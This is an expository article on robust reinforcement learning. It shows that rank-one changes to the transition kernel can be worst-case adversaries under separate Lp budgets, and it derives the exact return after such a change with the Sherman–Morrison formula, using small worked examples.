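# Rank-one changes to the transition model as a restricted adversary in robust reinforcement learning

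## Robust Markov decision processes and the adversary who chooses the transition probabilities

Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to act well over time when the model of the environment may be wrong. Its standard framework, the robust Markov decision process, treats this uncertainty as a game. A decision-maker commits to a policy, or rule for choosing actions, and an imagined adversary then picks the plausible model in which that policy does worst. The adversary is used to compute a guarantee and need not represent a real opponent.

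In the usual version, the adversary may shift each row of the transition matrix in a different direction. A more restricted adversary must shift all rows in the same direction, though by different amounts, which means subtracting a rank-one matrix. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, found that in some standard settings the restricted adversary does as much damage as the unrestricted one. Most of the evidence is mathematical, and the experiments are small.

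### The decision process and its return

A Markov decision process describes a system that is always in one of S states. At each step the decision-maker picks one of A actions and collects a reward R(s,a), and the system moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). These probabilities form the transition kernel P, a table with one row for each of the SA state-action pairs and one column for each of the S possible next states. Each row sums to one. The process is called Markov because the next state depends on the history only through the current state and action. A distribution μ gives the probability of starting in each state.

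A policy π is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. Averaging the kernel and the rewards over those probabilities leaves an S × S matrix P^π of state-to-state probabilities and a vector R^π of expected rewards. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward that arrives t steps ahead by γ^t, so that distant rewards count for less. The value function v lists the expected discounted total of rewards from each starting state. Because the t-th power of P^π holds the probabilities of being in each state after t steps, v is a geometric series in matrix form:

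v = R^π + γP^πR^π + γ²(P^π)²R^π + … = (I − γP^π)⁻¹R^π,

where I is the identity matrix. The return J averages these values over the starting distribution:

J = μᵀ(I − γP^π)⁻¹R^π.

The part of this formula to the left of R^π is the occupancy, d = μᵀ(I − γP^π)⁻¹. Its entry d(s) is the discounted expected number of visits to state s, so the return is the sum over states of d(s) times the reward per visit to s.

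Grand-Clément's lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) use an example small enough to compute by hand. The process starts in state s₀. Action a₁ leads to a good state G with probability g and to a bad state B otherwise; the other action, a₂, swaps these probabilities. The reward is 1 in G and 0 in B and s₀, and the process always returns to s₀ from G or B. With g = 0.6, discount factor γ = 0.9 and the policy that always plays a₁, the occupancy is about 5.26 for s₀, 2.84 for G and 1.89 for B. Since only G has a nonzero reward, the return is 2.84.

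### Why the model is wrong

All of this assumes that P is known, but in practice P comes from data or a simulator. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) starts from the first case, in which analysts estimate transition probabilities from historical records, ignore the statistical error, and compute a policy that is optimal for the estimate but may do much worse in the real system.

Robotics supplies the simulator case. Engineers train a policy in simulation because real trials are slow and costly, then move it to a physical robot. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, list the places where the simulated dynamics go wrong, and one of the plainest is the battery. Motor torque scales with the voltage that the battery delivers, the voltage drops under load and with age, and simulators rarely model this. A robot that gives the same command from the same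 posture therefore ends up somewhere else than the simulator predicts, which is exactly an error in a row of P. Contact is another source of error. According to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, simulators treat objects as rigid bodies with simplified surfaces and trade physical accuracy for speed. Training can make matters worse, since a policy may earn its high simulated return by exploiting such inaccuracies. (Robots have continuous states, whereas the theory here concerns finite tables. The example explains the motive and is not a case that the theorems cover directly.)

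### The worst case over a set of kernels

The estimated table is the nominal kernel, P̂. Around it the analyst draws an uncertainty set U, a collection of kernels that might be the true one. The robust return of a policy is its return under the least favourable member of U, and the decision-maker looks for the policy whose robust return is highest:

max over π of ( min over P in U of J ).

The adversary chooses the kernel after seeing the policy. A kernel that attains the inner minimum is called a worst kernel for that policy. It is an ordinary transition kernel, as *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) stresses, so standard methods apply once it has been found. A policy may have several worst kernels, and Grand-Clément shows that two of them can give the same return but different values for individual states. From here on, d denotes the occupancy under the nominal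 kernel.

In the three-state example, suppose that g could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9. Always playing a₁ has a nominal return of 2.84, but the return falls to 1.42 when the adversary sets g to 0.3. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin reaches G half the time whatever g is, for a return of 2.37. The coin toss is the robust choice, but if the estimate was right, its return is about 0.47 lower than that of always playing a₁.

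Research on uncertain transition probabilities goes back at least to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The modern theory took shape in the work of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*). They independently used sets of transition probabilities based on statistical confidence regions and showed that planning against these sets takes little more computation than ordinary planning. In Nilim and El Ghaoui's path-planning example, the robust route had a much better worst-case expected travel time, even with a crude guess at the level of uncertainty. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) built the set from an observed history so that it contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. The policy's actual return is then at least its worst-case return over the set, with the same confidence.

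### How the adversary's budget is divided

An Lp norm can measure how far a kernel may differ from P̂. For a vector x and p ≥ 1, the norm is ‖x‖_p = (Σ|xᵢ|^p)^(1/p). It is the sum of the absolute changes when p = 1, the Euclidean length when p = 2, and the largest absolute change when p = ∞. An Lp ball of radius β contains everything within distance β of its centre.

If each state-action pair has its own budget β(s,a), the adversary chooses each row of the transition table from a separate ball, ‖P(·|s,a) − P̂(·|s,a)‖_p ≤ β(s,a). Its choice in one row doesn't restrict its choices in the others. Iyengar called this independence "rectangularity", a term from economics that is still used, because the uncertainty set is a product of smaller sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals.

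When the adversary has a separate budget for each state, the rows for all actions in that state share a limit β(s), while different states remain independent. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) explains that the adversary can then no longer choose the worst row for every action at once, so the resulting policy is less cautious and typically performs better. However, the best policy may have to randomise, whereas with a budget for every state-action pair some optimal policy is always deterministic.

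The three-state example shows the difference, although it links the actions through g rather than through a norm. A low g makes a₁ worse and a₂ better, which is why the coin toss works. If each row instead ranges separately over the same values, the chance of reaching G can be as low as 0.3 under a₁ and, at the same time, as low as 0.1 under a₂. The coin toss then guarantees only 0.95, and always playing a₁ gives the best available guarantee, 1.42.

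A shared budget places one limit on the whole table, ‖P − P̂‖_p ≤ β, so that change spent in one row is unavailable elsewhere. Take 100 states, 10 actions and p = 2. If each of the 1,000 rows has its own limit of 0.1, the adversary can move all of them by 0.1 together, a total distance of about 3.2. Under a shared limit of 0.1 it can move a single row by 0.1 or every row by about 0.003. (For p = ∞ the distinction disappears, because a cap on the largest entry anywhere is the same as an equal cap in every row.)

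Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, argue for the shared budget because large errors in all rows at once are very improbable, yet kernels with such errors fill most of the volume of a set that gives each row its own budget. This argument is persuasive when the errors are scattered, as with sampling noise, but less so when they have a common cause. A simulator with the wrong friction coefficient, for example, is wrong in every contact state at once. For such errors, Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, propose a different coupling, in which a few underlying factors generate all the rows. Coupling also makes computation harder, since finding the worst kernel for general sets is NP-hard even for one fixed policy.

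Two further definitions come with the Lp ball. The conjugate exponent q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1, so that 1 pairs with ∞ and 2 with itself. It enters because an adversary who may choose any vector k with ‖k‖_p ≤ 1 can make the product kᵀv as large as ‖v‖_q and no larger. Changes to a row of probabilities must also sum to zero, which makes any constant added to all the values irrelevant. What remains is the value spread,

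κ_q(v) = min over w of ‖v − w**1**‖_q,

the distance from v to the nearest constant vector (**1** is the vector of ones). For q = ∞ it is half the gap between the best and the worst state, which comes to 0.5 in the three-state example under the policy that always plays a₁. If all states were equally good, the spread would be zero and redirecting transitions would achieve nothing.

Probabilities must also be non-negative (the validity constraint), but work on Lp balls tends to set this requirement aside. In their 2023 paper, Kumar and colleagues ignore it in practice and concede that the set may then include absurd models. The 2025 paper assumes a radius small enough to keep every kernel in the ball valid. If the nominal kernel contains a zero, no positive radius meets this assumption, because the ball includes kernels with a negative entry in that place. Zeros are common, and the three-state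 example has one because G never leads to B.

### Rank-one changes

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. A nonzero matrix has rank one when every row is a multiple of the same row. The table below shows a rank-one change to the transition probabilities of four state-action pairs with three possible next states. Each row of the change is a multiple of k = (0.5, −0.2, −0.3).

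| Pair | Nominal row | Multiple b | Amount subtracted, b × k | New row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.10, −0.04, −0.06 | 0.50, 0.34, 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.05, −0.02, −0.03 | 0.45, 0.22, 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.20, −0.08, −0.12 | 0.50, 0.28, 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 |

A rank-one change to the kernel is a new kernel of the form

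P = P̂ − bkᵀ.

The radius vector b has one entry b(s,a) for each row, which sets how far that row moves. The direction k has one entry for each next state. Its entries sum to zero, which keeps every row of P summing to one, and its norm is at most one, so that b alone sets the size of the change. When b(s,a) is positive, next states with a positive entry in k lose probability and those with a negative entry gain it. The rank-one restriction applies to the difference between the two kernels, so P itself can have any rank.

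Such an adversary can move probability from one group of states to another throughout the table, and move more in some rows than in others. It can also reverse the direction in some rows by making b negative there. The shifts in g in the three-state example, where a₂ gains what a₁ loses, are rank-one changes of this sort. The adversary cannot move probability from the first state to the second in one row and from the first to the third in another, because neither change is a multiple of the other.

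A rank-one adversary has far fewer free parameters than a general one. In a general change, each of the SA rows has S entries that must sum to zero, which leaves SA(S − 1) free parameters. A rank-one change has SA free parameters in b and S − 1 in k, minus one because doubling b and halving k gives the same product, for a total of SA + S − 2. With 100 states and 10 actions, the general adversary has 99,000 free parameters and the rank-one adversary has 1,098.

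Both adversaries act on the dynamics, unlike two others in the literature on robustness. An adversary who tampers with observations leaves the dynamics unchanged but makes the policy respond to the wrong state; in robotics this corresponds to errors in modelling the sensors. An adversary who tampers with actions replaces the chosen action with another, so the next state still follows some mixture of the rows that the model already contains for that state, whereas changing the kernel can produce rows that no action would give. But in 2023 Kumar and colleagues remarked that one common uncertainty set, in which the adversary dictates the next state with a small fixed probability, is equivalent to tampering with actions. The equivalence is complete only if the available actions can produce any next state the adversary chooses.

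A family with about one ninetieth of the parameters would be far easier to search for a worst kernel, provided it contains one. For which uncertainty sets does it contain one, and how much of the possible damage does the restricted adversary miss when it does not?

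## Proof for separate budgets: why the worst kernel is a rank-one change

Kumar and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for any fixed policy, the rank-one family contains a worst kernel when every state-action pair, or every state, has its own Lp budget. An adversary restricted to rank-one changes can therefore do as much damage as any other adversary with the same budgets. The proof solves the adversary's problem for one row of the transition table, then shows that the problem for every other row is the same except for scale. It assumes the budgets are small enough to keep all transition probabilities non-negative.

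### The worst change to one row

For a single state-action pair (s,a), we assume for now that the values v of the possible next states are fixed and known. The adversary replaces the nominal row P̂(·|s,a) with P̂(·|s,a) − x, where the entries of x sum to zero and ‖x‖_p ≤ β. This lowers the expected value of the next state by xᵀv, so the adversary chooses the x that maximizes xᵀv.

Since x sums to zero, subtracting a constant w from every value leaves xᵀv unchanged. Hölder's inequality, which bounds an inner product by the product of conjugate norms, then gives

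xᵀv = xᵀ(v − w**1**) ≤ ‖x‖_p ‖v − w**1**‖_q ≤ β‖v − w**1**‖_q.

The bound holds for every w and is tightest for the w whose constant vector is closest to v. The right-hand side is then βκ_q(v), the radius times the value spread, so no permitted change can lower the expected value by more than that.

One change costs exactly that much. Keep the same w and set x = βk, where

k(s′) = sign(v(s′) − w) · (|v(s′) − w| / κ_q(v))^(q−1).

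Suppose q is strictly between 1 and ∞. Because p and q are conjugate, (q − 1)p = q, so the sum of |k(s′)|^p is the sum of |v(s′) − w|^q divided by κ_q(v)^q, which is 1. The entries of k sum to zero because w minimises the distance, and setting the derivative of that distance to zero gives this condition. Therefore kᵀv = kᵀ(v − w**1**) = κ_q(v)^q / κ_q(v)^(q−1) = κ_q(v), so k attains the bound. Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Value Iteration for s-rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, reach the same answer with Lagrange multipliers, where the centre w comes from the multiplier on the sum-to-zero condition.

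The vector k is also the gradient of κ_q at v, so if the value of state s′ rises by a small ε, the spread rises by about k(s′)ε. The adversary thus moves probability from states with values above the centre to states with values below it. The norm determines how much each state's probability changes, and the formulas are simple in the common cases.

| p | q | Centre w | Value spread κ_q(v) | Direction k |
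|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | Midpoint of best and worst value | Half the gap between best and worst | ½ for the best state, −½ for the worst, 0 elsewhere |
| 2 | 2 | Mean | Square root of the summed squared deviations | Deviation from the mean, divided by κ₂(v) |
| ∞ | 1 | Median | Sum of the upper half of the values minus sum of the lower half | 1 above the median, −1 below, 0 for a middle state |

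Suppose four next states have values 9, 5, 4 and 2, and the nominal row is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The expected next value is 6.1. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can do the following.

| p | κ_q(v) | Direction k | New row | Expected next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.5, 0, 0, −0.5 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 5.10 | 0.78, 0, −0.20, −0.59 | 0.32, 0.30, 0.22, 0.16 | 5.59 |
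| ∞ | 8 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 | 5.30 |

In each case the loss is 0.1 times the spread. The losses don't rank the norms by severity, because a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move 0.05 of probability under the L1 norm and 0.20 under the L∞ norm. (Readers who check the last case against the closed forms in the 2023 paper will find a slip. For an even number of states, the printed direction leaves out the two middle ones. Here that would be (1, 0, 0, −1), which costs 7 per unit of radius instead of 8.)

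### The same value vector for every row

The values were fixed in that calculation, but in the real problem they depend on the kernel the adversary chooses. A change in one row alters the value of many states, which could alter the best change in every other row. So it isn't obvious that the adversary can optimize each row separately, let alone use the same v for all of them.

Grand-Clément resolves this by treating the adversary as the decision-maker in a second, ordinary decision process. The states are the same, an "action" in state s is a choice of transition probabilities for all the rows belonging to s, and the reward is the negative of the original one. Because the budgets are separate, the choice in one state does not restrict the choice in another, just as with ordinary actions. The standard theory then gives a single value vector that the adversary can use to optimise each state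 separately.

That vector is the robust value v_U, the solution of

v_U(s) = min over the permitted rows for s of Σ_a π(a|s) [R(s,a) + γP(·|s,a)ᵀv_U].

Exactly one vector solves this equation, because applying the right-hand side to any two vectors multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. That solution, v_U, is the worst-case value. For any kernel P in the set, R^π + γP^πv_U is at least v_U in every state, because v_U comes from a minimum over the set. Applying this update repeatedly preserves the inequality, because P has no negative entries, and the results converge to the policy's value under P, which is therefore at least v_U in every state. If a kernel attains the minimum in every state, the inequality becomes an equality, so the policy's value under that kernel is v_U and the kernel is a worst one for every starting state.

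The adversary can now choose each row separately, to make P(·|s,a)ᵀv_U as small as possible. This is the one-row problem again, with v = v_U. The rows differ in their rewards, nominal probabilities and radii, but the first two only add an amount that the adversary cannot change, and the radius only sets the scale. The direction depends on v_U and the norm, which are the same for all rows. With k = ∇κ_q(v_U), each row becomes P̂(·|s,a) − β(s,a)k, and stacking the rows gives

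P = P̂ − bkᵀ, with b(s,a) = β(s,a).

The theorem guarantees that some worst kernel has this form, but others may not. If two states tie for the best value under an L1 budget, the adversary can take probability from the first in one row and from the second in another. That kernel is just as bad for the policy, but the change has rank two. Rows for actions that the policy never plays can also change in any permitted direction.

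In practice, k is inconvenient because it depends on the robust value, which already includes the adversary's response, rather than the nominal value that an ordinary planning algorithm would return. In their later paper on shared budgets, Kumar and colleagues call the result insightful but note that it does not express the direction in nominal terms.

### When actions share a state's budget

With one budget β_s for each state, the adversary must also decide how to divide it among that state's actions. For finite p the constraint is that the p-th powers of the row changes, measured in the Lp norm, sum to at most β_s^p. Suppose that the adversary has assigned a radius b(s,a) to each row. The best change within each row is still b(s,a)k, so the expected next value from state s falls by

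κ_q(v_U) Σ_a π(a|s) b(s,a).

Only the sum remains to be maximised, and Hölder's inequality solves this problem too. The largest possible sum is β_s‖π_s‖_q, where π_s is the vector of action probabilities in state s, and the adversary reaches it with

b(s,a) = β_s (π(a|s) / ‖π_s‖_q)^(q−1).

The radii depend on the policy because changing an action's row causes a loss only when the policy plays that action. If the policy always plays one action, the whole budget goes to that action's row. If it plays two actions with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 and p = 2, their radii are 0.95β_s and 0.32β_s, and the loss is 0.79β_sκ₂(v_U), compared with β_sκ₂(v_U) for a deterministic policy. An even split reduces the loss to 0.71β_sκ₂(v_U). For p = 1, the adversary puts the whole budget on the most probable action, while for p = ∞, every row gets the full radius and randomising does not reduce the loss.

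This explains why the best policy may have to randomise under per-state budgets. Let Q(s,a) be the reward for action a plus the discounted expected next value, computed with the nominal kernel and the best robust value. In the 2024 paper, Kumar and colleagues show that the optimal policy plays only actions for which Q(s,a) exceeds the robust value of the state, with probabilities proportional to the (p − 1)-th power of the excess. Suppose p = 2, three actions have Q-values of 10, 9 and 8, and γβ_sκ₂ is 2. Always playing the first action gives a value of 10 − 2 = 8. Mixing the first two in proportions of about 69 to 31 gives 8.18, because the penalty falls by more than the average Q-value does. The third action's Q-value is below 8.18, so the policy never plays it.

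### The penalty and the robust return

Substituting the worst rows into the equation for v_U removes the minimum:

v_U(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [R(s,a) + γP̂(·|s,a)ᵀv_U] − γκ_q(v_U) Σ_a π(a|s) b(s,a).

The first part is the ordinary Bellman equation for the nominal kernel, relating the value of a state to the values of its successors. The second part is a penalty for uncertainty. Planning against a set of kernels thus reduces to planning with the nominal kernel and a lower reward, although the penalty depends on the values. One can find v_U by starting from any vector and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. With γ = 0.9, less than one per cent of the initial error remains after 44 iterations.

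Write b^π(s) for the policy's average radius in state s, Σ_a π(a|s) b(s,a). In matrix form the equation is

v_U = R^π + γP̂^πv_U − γκ_q(v_U)b^π,

and solving for the v_U that stands alone gives

v_U = (I − γP̂^π)⁻¹ (R^π − γκ_q(v_U)b^π).

Multiplying by the starting distribution turns the inverse matrix into the nominal occupancy d, and the robust return follows:

J_U = J − γ⟨d,b⟩κ_q(v_U), where ⟨d,b⟩ = Σ_s d(s) b^π(s).

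The loss is large when the policy often visits states whose rows can move far and when where the system goes next matters a lot. The formula still contains v_U, so we cannot yet compute the loss from nominal quantities alone. Inverting the perturbed matrix directly will remove this dependence on v_U.

The three-state example, under the policy that always plays a₁, provides a check. Suppose that only the row for a₁ in s₀ is uncertain, with an L1 radius of 0.2. State G has the highest value and B the lowest, so the adversary moves 0.1 of probability from G to B, and the chance of reaching G drops from 0.6 to 0.5. The spread is 0.5, as under the nominal kernel, and d(s₀) is 5.26, so the loss is 0.9 × 5.26 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.47, and the robust return is 2.37. Evaluating the policy directly with g = 0.5 also gives 2.37, which shows that the 2025 paper by Kumar and colleagues is wrong to omit the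 factor γ from the formula. Without γ, the formula would give 2.32.

### Robustness as regularisation

Regularisation adds a penalty to an objective to steer the solution away from undesirable choices. Researchers in statistics have long known that some penalties are equivalent to protection against worst-case data. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, cite such results for support vector machines, logistic regression and maximum likelihood estimation, which all amount to single-step decision problems. Fewer results existed for problems with many steps. Husain and colleagues had connected penalties on the policy to uncertain rewards. Eysenbach and Levine had shown that policies trained to stay random solve certain robust problems, and Derman and Mannor had bounded the effect of uncertain transitions without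 an exact formula for the penalty.

Derman and colleagues showed exact equivalences between robustness and regularization. They start from the robust value, which is the largest vector v that satisfies v ≤ R^π + γP^πv for every model in the uncertainty set. In each state, one worst-case constraint can replace all the others, and when the uncertainty set is a ball, the worst case has an explicit formula. If the rewards in state s may be off by a vector of Euclidean length up to α_s, the penalty is α_s‖π_s‖, which depends only on the policy. For a ball of radius β_s around the transitions, the penalty is γβ_s‖v‖‖π_s‖, which also depends on the values. The
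term "twice regularized" refers to this dependence on both the policy and the values.

This is almost the penalty derived above, but with the norm of v in place of its spread, because Derman and colleagues did not require changes to a row to sum to zero. Kumar and colleagues object in the 2024 paper that some kernels in such a set have rows that don't sum to one, and that the two penalties can lead to quite different results. For example, the four values 9, 5, 4 and 2 have a Euclidean norm of 11.2 and a spread of 5.1. If the decision-maker receives an extra reward of 10 at every step whatever happens, with γ = 0.9, every value rises by 100 and no decision becomes riskier, yet the norm rises to 210 while the spread stays at 5.1.

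Omitting the sum-to-zero condition also limits how much uncertainty the earlier method can handle. To guarantee that repeated updates converge, Derman and colleagues need a transition radius below (1 − γ)/(γ√S) for the Euclidean norm, or about 0.011 for 100 states and γ = 0.9. With the sum-to-zero condition and valid kernels, the updates converge at the ordinary rate γ. The 2023 proof of the rank-one result builds on the 2024 paper's corrected equivalence, despite being published first, and also identifies the kernel that produces the penalty.

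Kumar and colleagues conclude that policies are more robust when their values vary less between states. A policy's rewards can vary widely from one run to the next without any spread in its values, if its expected return is the same from every state. A single disastrous state, however, raises the penalty in every uncertain row, even if the nominal kernel never leads there.

### How far the assumptions reach

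The proof holds the policy fixed. A different policy generally has a different v_U and therefore a different direction k, and under per-state budgets the radii change too. No single rank-one change is worst for all policies, but the theorem holds for every policy, including the best one.

All rows must also use the same norm. If one row in the four-state example had an L1 budget and another an L∞ budget, their directions would be (0.5, 0, 0, −0.5) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which are not multiples of each other. Kumar and colleagues note that any common norm will do when each state-action pair has its own budget, although finding k for a norm other than an Lp norm may require numerical optimisation. With per-state budgets, the proof has to split the budget between actions before it solves for the rows. This works when the limit depends on each row's change only through that row's norm. For sets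 based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of distance between probability distributions, the 2023 authors warn that the rank-one structure might not hold. They leave open which convex sets have it.

The proof's most demanding assumption is that it can ignore the requirement that probabilities be non-negative. This admits absurd models. In the three-state example, G always leads to s₀, so the probability of staying in G is zero. An L1 radius of 0.2 in that row lets the adversary subtract 0.1 from this probability and add 0.1 to that of the remaining state, which gives the row (1, −0.1, 0.1). Kumar and colleagues defend the larger set as a suitable stand-in when an algorithm learns from samples without an explicit model.

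Ignoring the constraint can cause a large error. When every row in the example has a radius of 0.2, the penalised equation gives a robust return of 1.94, whereas the worst kernel with valid probabilities gives 2.26. The nominal return is 2.84, so the formula overstates the damage by more than half. Any solution of the penalised equation is still a lower bound on the robust value over the valid kernels, since those kernels offer the adversary fewer options in every state, but there is no guarantee that a valid kernel attains the bound.

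Another remedy is to forbid transitions that are impossible under the nominal kernel. In a grid world where each move covers one square, no permitted kernel should contain a jump across the map. In an appendix to the 2024 paper, Kumar and colleagues compute each row's value spread over only the next states that the nominal kernel allows. This gives more sensible models, and the penalty formula still holds with a separate spread for each row. But rows with different possible successors are then changed in different directions, so the changes no longer form a single product bkᵀ.

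## How much return a rank-one change can take away

The penalty formula for separate budgets, J_U = J − γ⟨d,b⟩κ_q(v_U), applies only to the worst kernel and depends on the robust value v_U. A standard formula from linear algebra gives the return after any rank-one change and uses only quantities computed from the nominal kernel.

### The return after a rank-one change

Computing a return means inverting the matrix I − γP^π. The Sherman–Morrison formula corrects a known inverse after a rank-one change, so nobody has to compute the new inverse from scratch. For an invertible matrix A and vectors x and y,

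(A + xyᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹xyᵀA⁻¹ / (1 + yᵀA⁻¹x),

as long as the denominator is not zero. Jack Sherman and Winifred Morrison published special cases around 1950, and Maurice Bartlett published this general form in 1951.

Under a fixed policy, a rank-one change to the transition table is also a rank-one change to the state-to-state matrix, P^π = P̂^π − bkᵀ. The vector b, written b^π above, contains the policy's average radius in each state. A direct derivation is about as short as substituting A = I − γP̂^π, x = γb and y = k, and it makes the result easier to interpret.

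Let u be the value function under the new kernel. Its Bellman equation is

u = R^π + γP̂^πu − γ⟨k,u⟩b.

Since ⟨k,u⟩ is a single number, this is the nominal Bellman equation with a reward that is lower by γ⟨k,u⟩b. Values are linear in rewards, so

u = v − γ⟨k,u⟩v_b,

where v_b = (I − γP̂^π)⁻¹b is the value function when b is used as the reward. To find the unknown number, take the inner product of both sides with k. This gives ⟨k,u⟩ = ⟨k,v⟩ − γ⟨k,u⟩⟨k,v_b⟩, and therefore

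⟨k,u⟩ = ⟨k,v⟩ / (1 + γ⟨k,v_b⟩).

The last step is to average u over the starting distribution, which turns v into J and v_b into ⟨d,b⟩:

J(P̂ − bkᵀ) = J − γ⟨d,b⟩⟨k,v⟩ / (1 + γ⟨k,v_b⟩).

Kumar and colleagues (2023) eliminate the unknown in the same way, but for the whole inverse matrix, and call the resulting lemma their core contribution. The formula doesn't depend on a norm or the shape of an uncertainty set. Once d, v and v_b are known, trying another direction takes only two inner products.

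### A two-state example

An example system has two states, G and B, and a discount factor of γ = 0.99. It starts in G. State G gives a reward of 1 at every step and moves to B with probability 0.01. State B gives a reward of 0 and returns to G with probability 0.1. The nominal return is 91.7, and no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Starting in B would give 83.3, so starting in G adds 8.4. Because each visit to G gives a reward of 1, the return is also the discounted number of visits to G. The remaining 8.3 discounted visits are to B.

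With the L1 norm, the harmful direction is k = (½, −½), so a radius of 0.1 moves 0.05 of probability from G to B. If the adversary does this in both rows, the system leaves G with probability 0.06 and goes back to it with probability 0.05, and the return falls to 50.0. In the formula, ⟨d,b⟩ is 0.1 × 100 = 10, ⟨k,v⟩ is half of 8.4, or 4.2, and the denominator is 1, so the loss is 0.99 × 10 × 4.2 ≈ 41.6.

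The factor ⟨d,b⟩, which also appears in the penalty formula, is the time spent in rows that move, weighted by how far they move. The factor ⟨k,v⟩ is the return lost by redirecting one step, per unit of radius, if the system follows the nominal kernel afterwards. The extra γ appears because the redirected step affects rewards only from the next state onwards.

But the system doesn't follow the nominal kernel from then on, and the denominator corrects for this. The entry v_b(s) is the discounted total of the radii at the states the policy visits from s, so it measures how exposed s is to further changes. If the adversary pushes the system towards more exposed states, ⟨k,v_b⟩ is negative, the denominator is below 1 and the loss grows. Pushing it towards less exposed states shrinks the loss. When both rows had a radius of 0.1, the two states were equally exposed, so there was no correction.

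Now suppose the adversary leaves G's row unchanged and cuts the probability of returning from B to 0. The system makes only 8.3 discounted visits to B, so the numerator, γ⟨d,b⟩⟨k,v⟩, is just 6.9. The return still falls to 50.3, because the denominator is 0.167 and dividing by it multiplies the loss by six. Subtracting the numerator alone would give a return of about 85.

The factor of six arises because each redirection leads to more redirections. Each visit to B now causes 0.1 redirections, or 0.099 after discounting. Each redirection puts the system in B instead of G, which adds 8.4 discounted visits to B under the nominal kernel. Those visits cause another 0.83 redirections, which cause another 0.69, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.83 + 0.69 + … is 5.97, the reciprocal of 0.167.

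The feedback can also work against the adversary. If the adversary moves 0.1 of probability only in G's row, it pushes the system into B, where it has no influence.

| Probability moved towards B | Numerator | Denominator | Loss | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in G's row | 76.3 | 1.83 | 41.7 | 50.0 |
| 0.05 in each row | 41.6 | 1 | 41.6 | 50.0 |
| 0.1 in B's row | 6.9 | 0.167 | 41.4 | 50.3 |

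The numerator is the loss predicted by extrapolating from a very small change. Here the predictions range from 6.9 to 76.3, while the real losses differ by less than 0.3. The real losses are this close by coincidence, but the prediction errors are systematic. Extrapolation underestimates the loss when redirected steps lead to further redirections and overestimates it when they lead away from them.

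The equation u = v − γ⟨k,u⟩v_b also gives the loss in each state, which is proportional to that state's entry in v_b. When B's return probability drops to 0, B's value falls from 83.3 to 0 and G's falls by 41.4, about half as much, because B is about twice as exposed as G. A state loses nothing if the policy can never reach a movable row from it.

Rank-one changes also arise without an adversary, whenever an analyst re-estimates one row of the kernel after observing a new transition. The Sherman–Morrison formula then gives the exact update to the inverse (*Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, 2021). Suppose the estimate of 0.1 for B came from ten observations. If the system stayed in B in an eleventh, the estimate would fall to 0.091 and the return to 91.0.

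### The worst direction in nominal terms

If every state-action pair has its own budget, a worst rank-one kernel uses the full radius in every row, so b is fixed and the adversary chooses only k. Comparing the new formula with the penalty formula then gives

κ_q(v_U) = max over k of ⟨k,v⟩ / (1 + γ⟨k,v_b⟩),

where k ranges over all permitted directions. This removes the robust value from the right-hand side. The two-state example confirms it for a radius of 0 in G's row and 0.2 in B's. The robust values are 50.3 and 0, so their spread is half the gap, 25.1. The nominal side gives 4.2/0.167, which is also 25.1.

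Kumar and colleagues derived this identity in 2025 and wrote that it might help with theory and the design of experiments, although they weren't yet sure how. It explains how the worst direction can differ from the one that the nominal values suggest. Suppose one direction takes away 5 per unit of radius and causes no feedback, while another takes away only 4 before feedback but has a denominator of 0.5. The second takes away 8 once feedback is included, so it is worse for the policy. The adversary may therefore steer the system towards a state that looks tolerable under the nominal kernel, because it can do more harm from there. If the adversary also chooses b, it has to weigh a third quantity, the time ⟨d,b⟩ that the policy spends in the rows the adversary has changed.

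The occupancy under the new kernel follows from the same inverse:

d_P = d − [γ⟨d,b⟩ / (1 + γ⟨k,v_b⟩)] kᵀ(I − γP̂^π)⁻¹.

When B becomes a trap, its discounted visits rise from 8.3 to 49.7, and G's fall by the same amount. The total stays at 100 because the entries of k sum to zero. The change in visits is easy to compute with a known kernel but harder to learn from samples, because the last factor is an occupancy whose "starting distribution" is k, which has negative entries. Kumar and colleagues noted in 2023 that it was unclear how to get an unbiased estimate of this term without a model.

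### Why the denominator is positive

The denominator is 0.167 here, and it stays positive as long as the nominal kernel and the new one are both valid. If it were zero or negative, the formula would make no sense as a loss.

Every kernel between two valid kernels is valid too, because a mixture of two probability distributions is a probability distribution. So P_t = P̂ − t bkᵀ is a proper kernel for every t from 0 to 1. Replacing b with tb turns the denominator into 1 + tγ⟨k,v_b⟩, which equals 1 at t = 0 and moves along a straight line as t increases. To become negative it would have to pass through zero. At that point,

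(I − γP_t^π)v_b = b + tγ⟨k,v_b⟩b = (1 + tγ⟨k,v_b⟩)b = 0,

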